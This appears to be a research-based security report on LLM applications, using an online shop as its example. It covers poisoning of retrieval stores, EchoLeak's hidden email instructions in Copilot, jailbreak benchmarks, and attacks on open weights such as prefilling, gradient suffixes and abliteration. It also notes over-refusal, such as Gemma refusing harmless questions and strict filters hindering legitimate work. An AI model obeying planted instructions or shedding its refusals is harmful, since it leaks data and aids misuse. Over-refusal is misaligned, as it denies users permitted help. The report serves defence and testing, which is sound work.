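Five planted passages in a store of a million can make up everything the model reads from it, because the model sees only the five passages that the search returns. If the application retrieved 20 passages, the same five could make up at most a quarter of them. Zou and colleagues found that the success rate fell once the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. But retrieving more passages is an unreliable defence. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and found that most still worked on Natural Questions regardless of how many passages the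 system retrieved.

The attack assumes that the attacker can add text to the store and predict what people will ask, though not their exact words. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. The experiments used questions with short factual answers, so these rates may not hold for open-ended requests for advice.

A further assumption is that the store holds little competing evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the planted passages outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. When Zhang and colleagues added correct passages to the store, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11%. (Their 62% isn't directly comparable with the original 97%, partly because they scored answers with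 a language model, while Zou and colleagues matched text.) A version of CorruptRAG, a later attack that optimises each planted passage individually, still succeeded 50% of the time on the enlarged store.

For the shop, this means poisoning is harder when several approved documents answer a question than when only one obscure passage does.

### Defences and their scores

Simple filters did little against PoisonedRAG. Removing duplicate passages left the attack's success rate unchanged, since the attacker can word each passage differently. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, also failed because the planted text was fluent.

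Reported results for later defences are much better. *TRIS* (2026) describes a layered filter that cut attack success on three datasets from 67% to 3%, 87% to 14% and 64% to 4%. Against an attacker who knew the design and rephrased passages to evade it, an additional consistency check reduced success on Natural Questions from 32% to 15%. The added delay was 16 to 19 seconds per query, which few shoppers would tolerate in a chat window.

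Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, give a reason to distrust many such scores. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. At least 8 of the 21 defence evaluations they surveyed used poison built this way, so a filter could score well by picking up this accidental clue. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the original passages, the search still returned 93% of them, but RAGuard, a published filter they rebuilt for the test, missed 76% of the poison, up from 19%.

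They also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations, including the one for TRIS, gave no false-positive rate for the filter as deployed. This rate matters because the chance of losing a clean passage grows with the number retrieved. If a filter wrongly discards 5% of clean passages and the application retrieves five clean passages per question, the filter discards at least one of them on about 23% of questions (1 − 0.95^5), assuming independent errors.

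*RAGSentinel* (2026) observes that a defence that reads only the text relies on material the attacker controls. An attacker can reword a passage more easily than change a reliable record of who supplied it. The shop could therefore answer returns questions only from documents that named staff have approved, and keep customer reviews in a separate index. This stops an anonymous reviewer from changing the answers about returns, but it fails if someone takes over a staff account.

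### Safe documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals when nobody has planted malicious documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to answer only from them. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. The rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

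The models gave unsafe answers even with retrieved sets that An and colleagues judged to be free of harmful answers, which made up 94.7% of the total. Dangerous information in Wikipedia is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
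| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents are more likely than safe ones to lead to an unsafe answer, but sets of safe documents were so much more common that they accounted for 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. Gemma's low rates of unsafe answers are misleading, because it also refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test, which suggests that it was poor at using documents at all.

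An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that some models put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the models learned to refuse questions asked without documents, and that a request to summarise sources looks too different to trigger a refusal.

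*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested these explanations more directly by controlling which documents the models received. It gave five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents including one with the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and documents on unrelated subjects. Every model was least safe when the answer was in the documents. Unrelated documents produced the safest behaviour, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the problem.

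The results for on-topic documents without the answer only partly support the earlier study. Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed near or below their rates without documents, Phi-4 rose slightly, and Qwen 2.5 rose clearly. The two studies used different models, questions and judges. An and colleagues also counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained harmful details that were useful. The evidence is strong that documents containing a harmful answer weaken refusals, but whether harmless documents do depends on the model.

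In either case, a model-level scan is a poor substitute for a test with retrieval. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe with documents on the topic. Retrieval can also make attacks fail. An and colleagues found that optimised jailbreak prompts that worked on models without retrieval failed once the prompt included retrieved passages. Neither study tested a current frontier model, so deployers should test their own models with documents like their own.

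### EchoLeak

Retrieved content can also cause a leak. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could retrieve that email later, when the employee asked an ordinary work question, and place it in the same context as internal files. Hidden instructions in the email then made Copilot leak confidential details through the address of an automatically loaded image, the same route as in the earlier product review example.

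The researchers found ways past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of sites from which the software could load images. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, along with an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation.

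A normal permission check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot followed an outside sender's instructions but read only what the employee was allowed to read. ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics* attributes this kind of damage to a combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and notes that removing any one reduces the exposure. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping text from outside senders apart from internal documents. This makes the assistant less useful for work that needs both, such as answering a supplier's email from the company's records.

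### Permissions before the search

Many leaks don't require a document from an attacker. Suppose the shop's assistant searches the whole knowledge base through one account that can read everything, and the system prompt tells the model never to reveal supplier prices. A customer asks what the shop pays for its headphones. The search finds the supplier file, which is the closest match, and the application puts the price in the prompt, so the price now stays secret only if the model follows the system prompt.

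That protection is weak because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, nothing in the model enforces the system prompt. If the model withheld the price 99% of the time, 1,000 attempts would still produce about ten leaks. Code that keeps the passage out of the prompt removes this route, because the model cannot repeat a price it never received.

The application should therefore check permissions before or during the search. It should take the customer's identity from her login and search only the passages she may read. If the model supplied the identity, a customer could pose as a buyer. Some applications search everything and remove forbidden passages afterwards. This also keeps those passages out of the prompt if they are removed before insertion, but if four of the top five are forbidden, the answer is based on only one.

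The permissions also have to stay current. If the shop withdraws an employee's access at noon but the index copies permissions only at midnight, he can keep reading the passages for twelve hours. A cache that reuses answers can cause a similar leak by giving a customer an answer the assistant wrote for an employee.

### What hosting changes

Poisoning the knowledge base works on both hosted and self-hosted models. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, it succeeded 97% of the time against both GPT-4, which OpenAI serves through an API, and the open-weight LLaMA-2 7B. Keeping the embedding model's parameters secret would not have helped much, since attacks on PaLM 2 succeeded 97% of the time with or without access to them.

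Self-hosting gives the operator more to protect. A company that runs the whole system has to put a password on the vector database, keep it off the public internet, encrypt its backups and update its software. The company also has to check where the embedding model came from, since that model determines which passages reach the language model. If the company replaces the embedding model, it has to reindex the documents and repeat the retrieval tests, because the search will return different passages.

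Renting the language model doesn't necessarily remove these duties, because many API customers run their own vector database and send the provider only the finished prompt. The provider receives every retrieved passage in that prompt, including confidential ones, and its retention terms apply to them. A customer who also rents the embedding model sends that provider the entire knowledge base during indexing, including passages that no question ever retrieves.

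A hosted provider may filter the prompt too. Its filter might stop a planted instruction that a self-hosted model would follow, but it might also block a question because the retrieved passage comes from a security manual. A scan with retrieval switched off would miss both effects.

### Testing a knowledge base

The most direct test for missing permissions uses a marked dummy record. The shop adds a fictitious supplier to the restricted file, with a random code that appears nowhere else. A tester logs in as a customer and asks questions that should match the record, then checks the search log and the assistant's answers for it. She repeats the questions from a purchasing account, because if that account can't find the record either, the test can't show whether permissions are missing.

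| Customer's search returned the record | Answer contained the code | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The permission check worked for these questions |
| Yes | No | The permission check failed, but the model did not repeat the code |
| Yes | Yes | The permission check failed and the data leaked |
| No | Yes | The code arrived by another route, such as a shared cache |

The second row shows why checking answers alone is not enough. If 300 answers contain no leak, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1%, and a more persistent customer might get the code. One line in the search log is enough to prove the fault, but in a finished product such as Copilot, a customer may not be able to see that log and would then have to rely on the answers.

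To test for indirect injection, the tester can plant a harmless instruction, such as one to include an invented word in the reply. She should submit it as an outsider would, perhaps in a product review, to learn whether such text reaches the index. Suppose she then asks 200 ordinary questions, the search returns the planted passage for 50 of them, and the invented word appears in 10 answers. The overall rate is 5%, but the model followed the instruction in 20% of the cases where it received the passage. An attacker who writes a passage that matches more questions could push the overall rate towards 20%.

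A test for poisoning replaces the instruction with a false fact about a fictitious product. The tester can vary the number of false and correct passages to find the mix at which the assistant's answer changes. To test refusals, she can ask the same harmful questions with no documents, unrelated documents and documents from the shop's own store. These tests don't check who can reach the vector database, so an infrastructure scan tries to connect to it from outside without a password.

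These tests are safest in a copy of the system, because a real customer could otherwise retrieve the false facts. Afterwards, the tester should delete the dummy records and repeat a few of the questions. If the invented word still appears, the index or a cache still contains the deleted text, and the shop would have the same trouble removing a real poisoned passage.

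## Whether hosted frontier models resist jailbreaks better than open-weight models

Hosted frontier models have an advantage against jailbreaks, because the provider can add filters around the model and improve them at any time. Providers differ in how well they use this advantage. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found no reliable jailbreak for two hosted flagship models but hundreds for two others. It is harder to say whether hosted models as a group resist jailbreaks better than open-weight models of the same size and age, because the studies discussed here vary several factors at once.

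### Two sources of resistance

As with Mistral Large 4, trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, but the provider's other defences stay on its servers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the report on FAR.AI's tests, describes several of these defences. Besides guardrails that check prompts and replies, a provider can use a reasoning monitor, which reads the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. This can reveal a harmful answer even if the final reply is encoded. A provider can also use an activation monitor, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state while it generates text. It can be harder to evade than a text filter because it depends on what the model is computing and not only on the wording.

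Providers can also suspend accounts that send suspicious requests and patch a model's defences for every customer at once. The FAR.AI team adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because it expected providers to have blocked the widely shared versions. A downloaded model's defences stay the same until its operator installs a new version or adds a filter.

A scan through an API usually measures the model's training and the provider's filters together, so two models with equal scores can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks without the filters. Suppose one hosted model would comply with 40% of a set of hostile prompts, but its provider's filters stop 95% of those attempts. Another would comply with only 4%, and its provider's filters stop half. Both score 2%. If an attacker learns to evade the filters, the first model's rate rises to 40% and the second's to 4%. The scores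 also may not reflect account monitoring, which may stop an attacker after a day of attempts without changing the result of any single prompt.

### A gap with several explanations

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has tested both kinds of model. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) covers eight open-weight models. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also tested the models in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the attacker's messages and adapted them to the replies. The conversations covered 96 harmful goals and five strategies, such as opening with innocent questions and escalating gradually. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation had reached its goal.

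*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) followed in May 2026 with tests of fifteen closed models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows attack success rates for six models from each study.

| Model | Weights | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 16.70% | 87.02% |
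| DeepSeek v3.1 | Open | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Open | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Open | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Closed | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Closed | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.19% | 11.16% |
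| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded 25.86% to 92.78% of the time against the open-weight models and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time against the closed ones. The ranges overlap heavily, but the average was about 64% for the eight open-weight models and 28% for the fifteen closed ones. Despite that gap, the two studies can't support the conclusion that closed models are more than twice as resistant.

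The two teams counted successes differently. Chang and colleagues scored each conversation as a success or failure, while Conley and Chang scored each attack, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. In the second study, 11.16% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attacks within a conversation succeeded independently, about 43% of conversations would contain at least one success, slightly more than the 39.66% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. If the successes were all concentrated in the same few conversations, the figure would stay near 11%. The difference between the two models could therefore be large or could come entirely from the different counting methods.

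Cisco's researchers chose the prompts differently too. For the closed models, they deliberately included many with a high success rate, while they drew the single prompts for the open-weight models at random from a private database, balanced across threats and techniques. The models also come from different generations. Mistral Large 2 dates from 2024, while the closed group included some of the newest models available in May 2026.

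Model size may also explain part of the results. Gemma 3 1B has only about a billion parameters, and its multi-turn attack success rate may be low partly because it couldn't produce a useful harmful answer. Chang and colleagues instead credit Google's emphasis on safety, but they infer this from Google's technical documentation and did not test it.

It is also unclear whether the refusals came from the models alone or partly from content filters. Conley and Chang describe their results as the behaviour of the models themselves, without the content filters of finished products, but an outside tester cannot switch off a filter that the provider applies to every API request. The open-weight study used both API endpoints and local copies, so a host's filters could have affected some of its results as well.

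Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming results. The earlier study used Cisco's own testing product and recommends professional AI security products. The numbers may still be accurate, and Cisco has no obvious commercial reason to favour closed models over open ones. But its interest is a reason to look for confirmation from testers with nothing to sell, especially on how large the risk is.

### The effect of model size

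*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. Pal gave ten open-weight and two closed models 400 harmful requests each, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. One classifier judged all the replies.

With the templates, the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 9.4% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 13.4%. The large open-weight models had similar rates, with 12.0% for DeepSeek-V3, 12.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 17.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. With 400 requests per model, the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance.

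The differences between large and small models were much greater. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the jailbreak success rate fell from 70.8% for the model with half a billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. This matters for self-hosting because many organisations lack the hardware for the largest models. If the online shop moved from a hosted frontier model to a 7-billion-parameter model on its own server, many more jailbreaks might succeed. The model's smaller size could be the main cause, and a larger open-weight model might fix the problem without a return to the API.

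Parameter count alone is a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, complied with 25.4% of the wrapped requests, while Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with 47 billion, complied with 41.0%. Pal ran the small models locally at reduced numerical precision and the large ones through hosted services, with different randomness settings, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from these differences. The judge was least reliable on the models that failed most often, although the broad gap between small and large models remained when Pal stopped counting incoherent replies as successes. All twelve models are now several generations old.

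### How far apart hosted providers are

Timm and colleagues tested only closed models, through their providers' APIs. Their results show how much the choice of provider matters, but not whether open-weight models are weaker. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and made 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, designed another 500.

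The requests asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains. To reduce the number of tests, the team first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. It then tried 24 new requests on the combinations that had worked on at least half, and used the full set of 72 only on those that again worked on at least half.

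| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. The counts are probably too low. Compared with human labels, the team's automated judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses.

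A model with a zero in the table may still have jailbreaks. After 1,000 random combinations fail, a true success rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 would work at that rate. All 500 expert combinations failed too, which makes such a high number less likely. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

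The team attributes the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, since both companies introduced such defences in 2025, and their previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. However, the team could not test the same models with the filters removed, so better training may account for some of the difference.

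A new version may not improve every defence. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. Providers have since released successors to the models in the table, which need separate tests.

Changing a model's settings can affect its jailbreak resistance as much as moving to a new version. Conley and Chang ran the same evaluation on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time without reasoning and 43.47% with it. A customer who turns reasoning off to get faster or cheaper replies could therefore lose much of the model's resistance without changing provider. A scan should use the exact settings planned for the application. This also applies to self-hosted models, since many open-weight models have a similar switch.

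The type of attack also changes which provider looks best. In the Cisco study, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed against 34.05% of single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks had a lower success rate against it than against any of the other fourteen models. GPT-5.4 failed against only 2.74% of single-prompt attacks, yet nearly a quarter of multi-turn attacks succeeded. A provider could truthfully advertise either score, so a buyer should ask which type of attack it covers.

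### When attacks seem to make a model safer

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) covers eight open-weight models but no closed ones, so it offers no direct comparison between the two. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published it in October 2026. The researchers accessed the open-weight models through Together AI, which hosts them, and left out closed models partly because some providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing.

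The team gave each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised with eleven single-prompt jailbreak methods. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark's main measure, the resilience gap, is the drop in the share of safe responses under attack, here from 88.92% to 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points.

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

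The gap measures only how much a model's rate of unsafe answers changes when requests are disguised, so a buyer needs the two underlying rates. A model with a negative gap can be less safe than one with a positive gap. For example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of plain requests and 15% of disguised ones has a gap of −5 points. A model that gives unsafe answers to 1% and 3% has a gap of +2 points but is much safer in both conditions.

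A negative gap also doesn't show why the attacks failed. The model may have given a harmless reply because it didn't understand the disguised request, in which case a more capable successor might understand it and comply. The judge may have missed harmful content in an unusual format. The model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request inside is innocent. That gives some real protection, but perhaps little against a new disguise. Maple and colleagues list these possibilities alongside genuine robustness and say their results don't distinguish between them.

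The choice of requests may also have raised the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests relative to disguised ones. The team kept only requests that, in plain form, had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models in an earlier screening. The disguised versions did not have to pass the same screening.

Another problem is that the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe on a human-labelled sample. At that rate, even a perfectly safe model would score about 38%, but the measured averages were 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have raised fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise and plan a better judge for the next version.

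The more dependable finding is that plain requests can miss unsafe behavior. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe responses 1.56% of the time, compared with 16.67% for disguised ones. Even with an imperfect judge, a gap that large suggests that self-hosters should not rely on a model's refusals of plain requests.

### The same weights in two places

Testing the same weights locally and through an API would isolate the effect of hosting more cleanly. Pal calls this the decisive control for separating a model's size from the way it runs, but did not carry it out. Pal cites a 2026 study of how models moderate sensitive topics, in which Lipphardt and colleagues found that a local copy of DeepSeek behaved differently from the API version. This is evidence that hosting can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show whether hosting makes jailbreaks harder.

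An organisation choosing between renting and self-hosting an open-weight model can run this test itself. It should first confirm that both copies are the same version, since Mistral, for example, continued training Mistral Large 4 between its API preview and the download. It should then match the numerical precision, system prompt, reasoning setting, randomness, maximum reply length and chat template (the code that arranges a conversation into the format the model reads) as far as the host allows. Both copies then get the same prompts, and the same judge scores the replies.

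Suppose she sends 500 hostile prompts to each copy and gets these results.

| | API copy complies | API copy does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy complies | 25 | 65 |
| Local copy does not comply | 5 | 405 |

The local copy complied with 90 prompts (18%) and the API copy with 30 (6%). The API's responses to the 65 prompts that succeeded only on the local copy may show why the rates differ. If the API returned a fixed error message, a filter probably stopped the request. If it returned a refusal in the model's usual style, the host may have added a hidden system prompt or loaded a different version of the model.

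The five prompts that succeeded only through the API may have done so by chance. The tester can check this by running the local copy twice. If the two local runs disagree on about ten prompts, chance could explain a difference of five, but a difference of 65 would still need another explanation.

The organisation could use this test to measure how much protection it would lose by moving that model to its own servers. It can't measure this for a closed model, because only the provider can run the weights without the filters.

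### Whether provider safeguards make a hosted model safer to build on

People often argue for renting hosted models because they have more safeguards and are therefore safer to build on. This argument has some merit, since a small team with a public, general-purpose chatbot may have no one who can build and maintain filters. FAR.AI's results suggest that such a team could get strong protection against known jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks by choosing the right provider. A provider can also learn from attacks on many customers, while a self-hoster sees only the attacks on its own system.

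The argument doesn't hold for hosted models in general, though. The same leaderboard includes a hosted flagship that an attacker with the right tools could jailbreak for about $58. In Cisco's tests, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning failed nearly as often as the worst open-weight model. Customers can't infer much about a model's resistance from the fact that it is hosted, and should ask for results on the specific model and settings.

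Provider safeguards may also target different risks from those that matter to the application. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyber attacks because they are among the most severe risks of misuse, but the shop is more worried about unjustified refunds and leaked orders. An instruction to approve a €400 refund contains nothing that a weapons filter is designed to catch, and only the shop knows that its limit is €100. In the earlier tests of poisoned knowledge bases, a false passage worked equally well on hosted GPT-4 and open-weight LLaMA-2. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions also did not stop EchoLeak.

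Strict safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Timm and colleagues had to use several open-weight models to rate the quality of their test requests because proprietary models often refused. A company that analyses malware or a hospital that treats poisonings could have similar trouble. Either may prefer a model whose filters it can adjust, even if that model does worse on a general jailbreak test.

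### Adding guard models to a self-hosted model

Self-hosters can build many of the same layers. One such layer is a guard model, a language model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or harmful. Because self-hosters control the serving software, they can also read the model's reasoning and internal state, which API customers often cannot.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, measured how much guard models help. They used one classifier to check prompts to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and another to check its replies. They compared several open-weight guards, all smaller than Qwen3-14B, and set each combination to refuse 15% of harmless requests so that no guard gained an advantage by blocking more.

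The team then used three published attack methods that reword or disguise harmful requests. Each method made repeated attempts, and a single success on a request counted as a failure of the defence. Many of the guards did badly. Google's ShieldGemma performed best overall among the models trained as guards, but an ordinary model, Gemma 2 9B, did better when its prompt included a few labelled examples. With Gemma 2 9B as the guard, none of the three methods succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no innocent use.

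Attacks still succeeded on a broader set of requests, many of which could have a harmless purpose. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that rewording works on these requests because it makes both the request and the answer look respectable. A shop would face the same difficulty if a customer asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, since the customer might be a worried parent.

The guard could also turn away many ordinary users. McKenzie and colleagues say that refusing 15% of harmless requests is impractical for most applications. If the guard refused the shop's customers at that rate, it would turn away 1,500 of 10,000 questions a day. Questions about headphones would probably trigger it less often, but the shop would have to measure this. The shop could make the guard more lenient, but more attacks might then succeed, and the zero on ClearHarm applies only to the stricter setting.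 The researchers also showed that attacks designed for such pipelines can get past them.

*TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in Taiwan, notes that it is also unclear how reliably guard models transfer between regional varieties of the same language. A self-hoster should test a guard on real questions from its own customers, including slang and local product names. It could instead rent a moderation service such as Azure AI Content Safety, but that means sending customers' text to an outside company, which it may have chosen self-hosting to avoid.

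An organisation choosing between a hosted and a self-hosted model should compare the two complete systems at the same rate of wrongly blocked questions. Suppose a shop's hosted option lets through 3% of attacks and blocks 1% of ordinary questions, while a self-hosted model with a guard lets through 2% and blocks 6%. The self-hosted option looks slightly more secure. But if it lets through 8% of attacks once the guard is relaxed to block only 1% of ordinary questions, the hosted option is better on this test. The shop would still have to test both systems with the refund tool and a planted product review.

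## What attackers gain when the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can study the model privately on their own machines for as long as they like. The resulting risk to an organisation that self-hosts the model depends on who the attacker is. Many of the highest attack success rates come from people attacking their own copy, which is much easier than attacking someone else's service.

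### Misusers, customers and intruders

Suppose the online shop runs its assistant on an open-weight model. The table shows three people who might attack that model.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What public weights add |
|---|---|---|
| A misuser with a private copy | The weights, the serving software and every setting | Everything, since there would otherwise be no copy |
| A hostile customer of the shop | The messages sent to the assistant, and perhaps a product review | A practice copy |
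| An intruder on the shop's server | The shop's model files or serving software | Knowledge of how to alter the model |

The misuser might make the model write malware or explain how to build a weapon. This concerns the public and the developer who released the weights, but it doesn't involve the shop's systems. The shop couldn't prevent it by renting a closed model, because the open model's weights would still be public.

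An organization that hosts a model with public weights faces attacks from both users and intruders. Users can only send text to the hosted model, but they can use a downloaded copy to find promising attacks. An intruder can change how the hosted model runs, but only after breaking into the server. A review by Zhou and colleagues similarly separates users who can only send queries from attackers who tamper with a model's files before deployment.

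### What access to the weights permits

An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the model's output. The attacker can then use them to search for text that makes a compliant reply more likely. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, in which the attacker adds a suffix to the request and repeatedly replaces the suffix's tokens with ones that work better. Someone who sees only the model's replies has much less information to guide the search.

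The person running a model can also write the start of its reply, which is called prefilling. A model chooses each token based on the request and the tokens already in the reply. For a request *x*, it normally draws its first token from P(*y*₁ | *x*). If the attacker fixes the first *k* tokens, the model draws the next one from P(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ). Safety training often teaches a model to start its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. If the attacker makes the reply start with agreement instead, a refusal becomes less likely.

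Attackers also control decoding, the step that picks each token from the model's probabilities. They can make that choice more random, generate hundreds of replies and keep one that complies.

Finally, an attacker can change the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can teach the model to stop refusing. Abliteration does this without training, by finding a pattern in the model's internal state linked to refusal and editing the weights to remove it.

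Of these techniques, only the search for hostile text produces something that the shop's customer can type into a chat window.

### How well prefilling works

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models. They used 179 clearly harmful requests and wrote five versions of each prefill for every request, so the attacker had 115 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated the reply as strongly helpful.

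At least one attempt succeeded on nearly every request for almost all the models. Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the recent large models, gave at least one harmful answer on 75% of requests. The large number of attempts explains part of this, since 115 tries without any prefilling got a harmful answer from DeepSeek-R1 on 83% of requests. But five attempts with the single best kind of prefill succeeded 74% of the time against GLM-4.7 and more than 90% of the time against several other models.

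Larger models were generally no more resistant to prefilling than smaller ones, whereas in Pal's results they were much more resistant to jailbreak prompts. A self-hoster who chooses a larger model may therefore get better protection against hostile customers, but not against anyone who can write the start of the model's replies.

Prefilling can also make a model less capable. Prefills placed in the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b succeeded 25% of the time. When the attack skipped the reasoning stage, success rose to at least 99%, but the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. A prefill designed for this model succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points.

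Struppek and colleagues mostly used general requests that needed little reasoning. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so their results show only that the models stopped refusing.

Outsiders can write the start of the model's reply, or prefill it, if the shop lets them reach the serving engine directly and the engine accepts partly written replies. The shop's application prevents customers from doing this if it always places their text in the user's message.

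### Training refusals away

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks.

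The biology training helped, but the model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model stayed below the "High" risk level in both fields.

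OpenAI was testing its own product and used the results to support releasing it, although the method was stricter than measuring refusals. The reassuring part of the result is also dated, because it depended on what gpt-oss could do in 2025 and open-weight models have since become much more capable. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. The finding that an attacker can remove the refusals does not depend on the model's ability in the same way.

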